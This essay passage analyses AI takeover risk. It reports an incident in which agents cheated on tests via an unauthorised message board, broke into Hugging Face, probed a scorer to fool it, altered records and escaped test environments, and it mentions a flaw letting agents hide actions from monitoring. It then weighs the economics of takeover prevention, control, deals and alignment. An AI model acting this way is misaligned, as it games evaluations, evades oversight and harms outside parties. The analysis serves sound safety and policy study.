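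OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

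In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but that was only part of the explanation. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to cheat but mistakenly worried that the scorer would disqualify them for using it. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

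So this wasn't a takeover attempt. The agents were trying to get good scores on a test, and nothing in the summary suggests they expected their plan to give them control over humanity's future. The same is true of the agents, including Anthropic's Claude, that took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

The intrusion counts as a warning shot, and it resembled a takeover attempt in some ways. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. Karnofsky assumed that many AIs would cooperate, and many did in this case, some even though it worsened their own results. But they were mostly copies of one model taking similar tests, so the incident provides little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies, with different goals, would trust each other.

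It also doesn't show whether an AI that did want power would reveal itself so early. These agents were mainly trying to fool a computer program, so they had less reason to hide from people than an AI with a long-term plan would. The evidence about their motives is also limited, because Fortune notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7–13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

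That earlier behaviour is the clearest evidence from this case on whether small failures prevent larger ones. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI didn't prevent the attack despite having weeks of warning and an obvious interest in doing so.

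### What changed afterwards

OpenAI responded much more seriously to the larger failure, but another followed in September, when one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

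This is the kind of learning the hopeful argument depends on. An AI's failure led the company to use other AIs to find weaknesses before a more capable model could. Other organisations also benefited, because the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by a lot of web software. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

But the pause was short, and there is little independent evidence that the new defences are good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Their investigation of the July attack also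 didn't cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its planned improvements.

These measures also deal mainly with containing AIs, and OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether the developer's planned changes would address that, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would be AI's closest equivalent to NASA's search for the damaged wire, and it might show whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't yet find the equivalent fault in an AI.

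Without investigations like this, it will be hard to tell whether the defences are working. If OpenAI reports fewer escapes next year, its security may be stopping them, or its agents may have stopped trying or become better at avoiding detection.

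## What should be done first if success is unlikely?

Even if a takeover attempt would probably fail, governments and AI companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one, and on which part of the danger. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an attempt and a 2% chance that it succeeds, and that success would kill 4 billion people, roughly the half of humanity that Greenblatt guesses. The expected deaths from success are

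$$0.20 \times 0.02 \times 4\text{ billion} = 16\text{ million}.$$

The chance of a failed attempt is $0.20 \times 0.98$, or 19.6%, so failure adds more than 16 million expected deaths only if it would kill more than about 82 million people on average. For comparison, Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the death toll of COVID-19 at more than 7 million. The average would still reach 82 million if one in ten failures killed 820 million people and the rest killed nobody.

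This threshold doesn't depend on how likely an attempt is, but it falls quickly as success becomes less likely.

| Success probability | Average deaths per failure that would match the deaths from success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
| 10% | 444 million |
| 2% | 82 million |
| 0.1% | 4 million |

### Present people and future generations

Counting deaths leaves out the fact that people can't undo a successful takeover. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war could probably rebuild civilisation. Parfit thought the second would be far worse because there would be no future generations.

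A failed takeover with a terrible death toll is like the first war. A successful one could be more like the second even if it killed few people, since humanity would never again decide its own future. If we count that loss as equivalent to 80 billion deaths, ten times the present population, a failed takeover would have to kill about 1.7 billion people on average for the risk of failure to matter as much as the risk of success.

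Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should worry mainly about a successful takeover, unless a failed attempt could also ruin the future permanently. Someone who counts only people alive today has more reason to prepare for the pandemics and blackouts that a failed attempt might cause.

### Are these probabilities too small to act on?

One objection is that a small chance of an enormous loss shouldn't decide policy. Reasoning from such small chances can certainly go wrong. If a stranger threatens to destroy a trillion inhabited planets unless you hand over your wallet, the chance that he can do it is almost zero, but multiplying that chance by a large enough loss seems to show that you should pay.

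In the example above, the chance of a successful takeover is 0.4%, or one in 250. People take risks of that size seriously. By Jones's estimate, COVID-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) in response. The chance that the stranger is telling the truth is far smaller than one in 250, so rejecting his demand doesn't commit anyone to ignoring the risk of AI takeover.

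A better objection is that nobody has measured the 2%. Someone who offers that figure might have no good way to tell whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%, and at 0.02% the expected deaths would fall from 16 million to 160,000. But this uncertainty doesn't justify using the lower figure. If the two are equally likely, the average success probability is about 1% and the expected deaths are about 8 million.

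A single project, such as a research grant, might lower the risk by only one in a million. But if a thousand such grants would together lower it by one in a thousand, a funder who rejects each one for being too small gives up the whole reduction.

Thorstad questions how much a reduction in existential risk is worth. His paper *High risk, low reward* argues that reducing the risk is less important when the risk is high, because if humanity faces great danger in every century, surviving this one doesn't make a very long future likely. Many philosophers think instead that reducing existential risk is astronomically important, and more so the higher the risk is.

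A simple model shows how this works. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and the risk of an existential catastrophe is $r$ in each. Surviving this century is then worth

$$v + (1-r)v + (1-r)^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{r}.$$

Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of $v/r$, where $v$ is the value of one century and $r$ is the risk per century. That comes to one century of value if the risk is 1% per century, and a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth $r \times v/r = v$, or one century, however high the risk was.

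The main reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000 centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about ten centuries. Thorstad thinks this is the best way to defend the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, but he finds the hypothesis poorly supported. It has some appeal for AI takeover, because people who had learned to build trustworthy AI might not face the same danger again. But they would still face other dangers, and someone might later build a less trustworthy AI.

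Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies three errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. He argues that correcting them might lower that value enough to threaten the case for reducing the risk at all. This seriously challenges any case that depends on the far future, but a case based on people alive today, such as Jones's, avoids most of it.

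### How much spending would be worthwhile?

Jones imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than GDP per person (about $85,000).

How much of this the society should spend depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main example assumes that

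- there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years;
- spending could eliminate at most half of it;
- spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half;
- future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives the results when one assumption changes.

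| Change to the main example | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending could eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

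So a low chance of a successful takeover could greatly change Jones's answer. In the example at the start of this section, a 0.4% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity gives an average person a 0.2% chance of dying. If spending works as well as in Jones's main example, the best amount to spend under his approximate formula is zero for any risk below about 0.33%. A society that cared only about people alive today would therefore spend nothing to prevent successful takeovers. If failed attempts doubled the expected deaths, the risk would be 0.4%, and some spending would be worthwhile. Some spending would also be worthwhile if the society counted as many future people as present ones, because the cut-off would fall to about 0.11%.

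But a government shouldn't take the zero literally. In the model, how much the first dollar achieves depends on how much a whole year's GDP would achieve. In practice, some precautions, such as fixing a known security flaw, achieve a lot for little money and could be worthwhile at a much lower risk. Jones also had no data behind his figures for how effective spending would be, so his results are better evidence that a 1% risk would justify a great deal of spending than that 15.8% of GDP is the right amount.

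*The Economics of p(doom)* draws the stronger conclusion that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that the world currently invests far too little. If eliminating the risk were impossible, a planner with a realistic aversion to risk might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The main exception is a planner who thinks growing wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, who might accept the risk but would still pay a lot to reduce it.

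### What each measure changes

Carlsmith divides the ways of preventing an AI from seizing power into two kinds. *Option control* shapes what an AI can do and what would follow from it, and *motivation control* shapes what it wants. He thinks research has concentrated too much on the extremes of building an AI that people could trust with almost any amount of power and building security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Most safety among humans falls between these extremes. We make crimes hard to get away with and also teach children that crime is wrong.

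The table compares five measures at low and high success probabilities.

| Measure | What it changes | If success is unlikely | If success is nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making success harder | The AI's chance of winning | Keeps the chance low and may deter an attempt | Does little unless it makes success much less certain |
| Deals or rights | What the AI gets by cooperating | A small share may be enough | The AI may want nearly everything |
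| Shaping motives | What the AI wants and what it refuses to do | Fairly good motives may be enough | People must be able to trust it with absolute power |
| Detecting and answering early failures | The number of later attempts and their chances | People can learn from the first attempts | The first attempt may be the last |
| Resilience | The harm from failed and partial takeovers | Could prevent many of the expected deaths | Does little |

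The effect of a low chance of success is clearest in deals, because an AI with worse odds will settle for less. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth nothing, an AI with a 2% chance of success will cooperate in return for anything worth more than 2. At 99%, the offer would have to be worth more than 99, and people would have to give up almost everything they were trying to protect.

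Deterrence depends just as much on the AI's chance of success. If people make failure worse for the AI by 10 units, the expected value of an attempt falls by 9.8 units at a 2% chance of success but by only 0.1 at a 99% chance. If an AI is almost sure to win, people therefore have to rely mainly on its motives or not build it. *Misalignment or misuse?* similarly argues that laws and institutions can't restrain an AI that is assumed to be powerful enough to defeat them. They can still affect whether anyone builds and releases it.

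But if AI isn't built, people might miss the chance to become much richer and healthier. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates the largest one-time risk of killing everyone that people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The limit is 33% if they aren't very averse to risk, but 2% or less if they are more averse. If AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept about 25%. A 90% chance of extinction, like MIRI's estimate, is far above all of these limits. A 0.4% chance of takeover is well below most of them, so it is a much weaker reason not to build AI and mainly a reason to build it carefully.

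If success is unlikely today, the first priority should be to keep it unlikely as AIs become more capable. In the example at the start of this section, halving the success probability from 2% to 1% would prevent 8 million expected deaths. Stopping the probability from rising to 20% would prevent 144 million, not counting deaths from the extra attempts that better odds would encourage. A company with good security now may therefore gain more by making sure its security keeps up with its next few models than by perfecting it for the current one.

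Detecting early failures matters most when there could be many attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, have about an 18% chance of producing at least one success. If people notice the attempts and prevent any more after the third, the chance is about 6%. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a small example of a developer stopping work after its AIs misbehaved.

Deals and rights are harder to judge because they can also make a takeover easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an AI with more freedom would have less reason to deceive people, since it could pursue its goals openly. But it would also start any takeover attempt with more power. Suppose a deal raises the value of cooperating from 1 to 3, on the same scale as before. This would deter an AI with a 2% chance of success, but not if the money and legal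 rights in the deal also raised that chance to 5%. Small payments with strict limits on how the AI can use them might therefore be safer than a general grant of rights.

Shaping an AI's motives helps whatever its chance of taking over, and if that chance is low, the motives don't have to be perfect. But people also want the AI to be useful, which makes its motives harder to shape. Carlsmith notes that an AI running a company has to seek some kinds of power, such as customers and market share, so its developers can't simply make it averse to power in general. They could keep it locked away with nothing to do, but then it would be of little use.

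Deterrence also can't make an AI do its best. An AI that has decided not to rebel might still put little effort into checking another AI's work, and those checks might be the only reason a takeover is unlikely to succeed.

Resilience limits deaths from failed takeover attempts and helps people cope with losing some territory or institutions. Many of the preparations that build resilience would be useful even if no AI ever attempted a takeover. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment and tracking new pathogens, which would also help against bioterrorism or a natural pandemic.

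### Takeover among other priorities

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that everything depends on whether people align AI. On that view, humanity either fails and loses control forever, or succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they list a range of "grand challenges" that would result. AI takeover is one. Others are

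- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones;
- a person, company or country gaining most of the world's power;
- technology that lets one group make its values permanent;
- the treatment of AIs that may be conscious;
- the division of resources in space;
- competition that rewards whoever takes the most risks;
- damage to people's ability to work out what is true.

They also include missing the chance to share enormous wealth, and developments that nobody has thought of yet.

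A development counts as a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this on a scale from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A 0.4% risk of takeover could qualify. If the future would otherwise reach halfway up the scale on average, and a takeover would lose all of that, eliminating the risk would raise expected value by 0.2% of the scale. Eliminating only a quarter of the risk would raise it by 0.05%, which is too little to qualify.

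Low odds of takeover also make the other challenges more important. If there were a 90% chance of losing control to AI, a reform that prevented dictatorship would matter only in the remaining 10% of cases. If the chance is 0.4%, the reform matters in almost every case, so it is worth about ten times as much.

A defender of the all-or-nothing view could reply that aligned superintelligence will deal with these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some of the problems will arrive before it does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before then. There may also be very little time to respond. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within a day would have led to a much riskier course.

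MacAskill and Moorhouse still think takeover receives far too little attention, and they say little about it only because others have covered it well. Their argument is a good reason to work on more than takeover, but it doesn't show that any particular challenge on their list deserves more money. Some of their proposals could raise or lower the risk of takeover. For example, they want many parties to keep access to leading AI so that nobody gains too much power. Rival AIs might help stop a takeover, but there would also be more developers who might build an AI that attempts one.

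### Preventing misalignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar tension within alignment research. An AI that reliably does what its operators want could help a dictator as easily as a doctor. An unreliable one would be much less useful to either, because nobody could count on it to carry out a long plan.

They argue that some existing alignment techniques probably do make misuse easier. One technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another changes the activity inside the model's network, for example to make the model more honest. Someone with enough access can also use either technique to make a model worse by removing the developer's safeguards, sometimes with very little extra training. A government could also force a company's own engineers to do this.

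Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. An AI that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would resist helping one group dominate the rest, although someone might later retrain it. They also don't conclude that people should give up on alignment, since the reduction in takeover risk could outweigh the increase in misuse.

Whether research to prevent takeover attempts is worth doing depends partly on how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose a research programme would cut the chance of an attempt from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of catastrophic misuse by half a percentage point. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the programme lowers the risk of a successful takeover by five points and is clearly worthwhile. If an attempt has only a 2% chance of success, the programme lowers that risk by 0.2 points and does more harm than good.

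People misusing AI might be much more likely to succeed in taking over than an AI acting alone. A president or general already has soldiers, money and legal authority, whereas an AI might have to obtain all of them in secret. So evidence that an AI would probably fail to take over is much less reassuring about a person with an AI's help.

But people can't treat the 2% success probability as fixed when they decide how much alignment research to do. It might be low only because other AIs are guarding against one that would try to take over, and those guards have to be trustworthy. Suppose the success probability would be 10% without the research programme. The takeover risk would be 2% without the programme ($0.20 \times 0.10$) and 0.2% with it ($0.10 \times 0.02$). The programme would lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points, more than three times what it adds through misuse.

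Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest other measures that reduce both risks: slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm an AI does. They are less sure about letting everyone download powerful models, which helps outside researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards. People who disagree about the chance that a takeover would succeed will often disagree about how much alignment research to fund, but they could still agree to start with measures that reduce both risks.
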